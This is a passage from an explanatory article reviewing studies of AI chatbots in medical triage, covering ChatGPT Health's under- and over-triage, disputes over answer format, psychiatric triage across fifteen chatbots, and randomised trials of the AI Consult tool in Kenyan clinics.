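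At the other extreme, 64.8% of its responses over-triaged problems that people could safely watch at home. The rate was 95.3% when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included measurements.

### The effect of a reassuring remark

In the study's data, reassurance from friends or relatives had a much milder effect than reports of the study described. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), for example, states that ChatGPT Health was almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms after such reassurance.

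On the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted four times as often in responses with a remark (13.3%) as in those without one (3.3%). The "12" is an odds ratio from a statistical model, not a ratio of probabilities. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, as Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers.

Most of the shifts were also harmless by the study's own standard, since only about 3 of 480 responses on these vignettes fell below the acceptable range. When there was a single right answer and the patient needed care within 48 hours, the remark had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13.4% of these responses with a remark and 17.9% without one.

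In one test case, the patient had been thinking about taking a lot of pills. A suicide warning banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 with normal results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the alerts appeared more reliably when the risk was lower.

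Six further scenarios about suicidal thoughts don't show such a clear pattern. In four of them, the banner never appeared. In another, it appeared more often with laboratory results than without. Overall, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses, so "unpredictable" is a better description than "inverted", though that is still a serious fault in a safety feature.

### The dispute over the answer format

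Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, answer with one of four letters and not ask questions. According to Advisory Board, OpenAI responded that people don't use the product this way and that it was designed for follow-up questions. The researchers argued that real patients give less complete information, so the error rate in practice was unlikely to be lower.

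Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. Their first study used 17 scenarios of their own. For the one about asthma, they kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer, asking each model 25 times:

| Model | Sent the patient to emergency care, one letter | Sent the patient to emergency care, free text |
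|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This result comes from only one case, which a language model wrote under a doctor's direction. The team, which works in Australia, also couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available there.

On the original study's asthma case without measurements, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions even though it had to pick a letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7, so a single vignette is evidently a bad way to decide which model is safer.

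A later version of the paper added a second study, which used all 60 of the original vignettes and six models. It did not support the idea that free text solves the problem:

| Question and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
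| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The 50% does not clearly confirm the original finding, because every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no option between "within 24–48 hours" and the emergency department, and the two model judges that converted the text into letters chose "within 24–48 hours" for these answers. For a patient with worsening asthma, going to a clinic today is less safe than going to an emergency department now, but much safer than waiting two days.

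The four emergency vignettes in this table included no remarks that might sway the answer and no obstacles to care. Even so, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four, according to the original data. The 52% figure therefore isn't valid as a general rate for AI chatbots, and format clearly affects such figures. But ChatGPT Health's repeated error on the asthma case remains unexplained.

OpenAI's main objection is also still untested, because neither team let the chatbot ask a question and receive an answer. Participants in the British trial could have a full conversation and still did poorly, though with older models. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records. The January results may therefore not apply to the current product.

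### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots make almost the opposite mistake on psychiatric cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in March 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 vignettes, and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a message from the patient or someone close to them.

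Of the models' 415 responses to emergency cases, 23 recommended care that was not urgent enough, an under-triage rate of 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The rate was 8.1% among cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies. The 23 responses all advised care within 24 to 48 hours, and all expressed high confidence.

Of the 786 wrong answers at all levels of urgency, 97% were too urgent. The table compares accuracy at each level with ChatGPT Health's on vignettes with a single right answer:

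| Right level of care | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | ChatGPT Health, mostly physical illness |
|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | 46.2% | 35.2% |
| Within a week (psychiatric) or a few weeks (ChatGPT Health) | 19.6% | 93.0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| Emergency care now | 94.4% | 48.4% |

The chatbots missed few emergencies, but those that missed fewer tended to over-triage more. They mostly ranked the cases sensibly by urgency but differed in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Cutoffs are easier to fix than a failure to recognise danger, and adjusting them for each chatbot improved accuracy without increasing missed emergencies.

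Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among clinicians. Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same triage level only 63% of the time, and they agreed less on the middle levels. But even among cases on which clinicians clearly agreed, accuracy was still lowest for those needing care within a week.

The messages also contained every fact needed for triage and were typically 564 words long, whereas someone in a crisis might write one line. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and a third is a contractor there.

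### Doctors with a model's help

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging a model's suggestions. In 2024, Goh and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, to test whether GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose cases. The median scores on the six unpublished cases, which the Boston study of o1-preview later reused, were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

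So the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. Bean and colleagues see their own result as the same problem in the general public, and cite research in which health professionals had trouble judging when to accept an AI system's advice.

The problem doesn't always occur. On the Boston study's five management cases, help from GPT-4 raised physicians' scores almost to the level of GPT-4 alone. This may be because it is easier for doctors to add a good suggestion to a plan than to give up a diagnosis they already have in mind. Both comparisons used written cases and a model from 2023.

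### Trials in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. A tool called AI Consult reads the officers' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, was a partner in the study.

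A later randomised trial is more important because it measured what happened to patients. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first trials anywhere to measure this for generative AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. AI Consult used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

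| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 42% | 46% |
| Adults identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 50% | 54% |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

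An expert panel decided which cases counted as treatment failures. The failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues' main estimate was 23% lower odds of failure with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If its patients tended to be sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. That is a good reason to adjust, but a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients.

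Clinical officers with AI Consult kept better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of finding an appropriate diagnosis, a complete note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. Some of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care, since the tool checks what the clinician has typed.

Good advice also had limited effect because clinicians often didn't take it. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 71.6% of cases.

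The choice of outcome may have hidden some benefits too. McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to a model, such as note quality, and measures that matter more to patients but have many other causes. Most of the Kenyan patients had infections or fevers, and very few got worse, whatever their clinician did. Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that AI Consult had helped her notice a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect, but finding it might not change the baby's outcome at two weeks.

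Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. At a cost of four US cents per patient, even a benefit that small would be worthwhile. But the trial had fewer than 5,000 patients in each group. It would have needed roughly 11,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.
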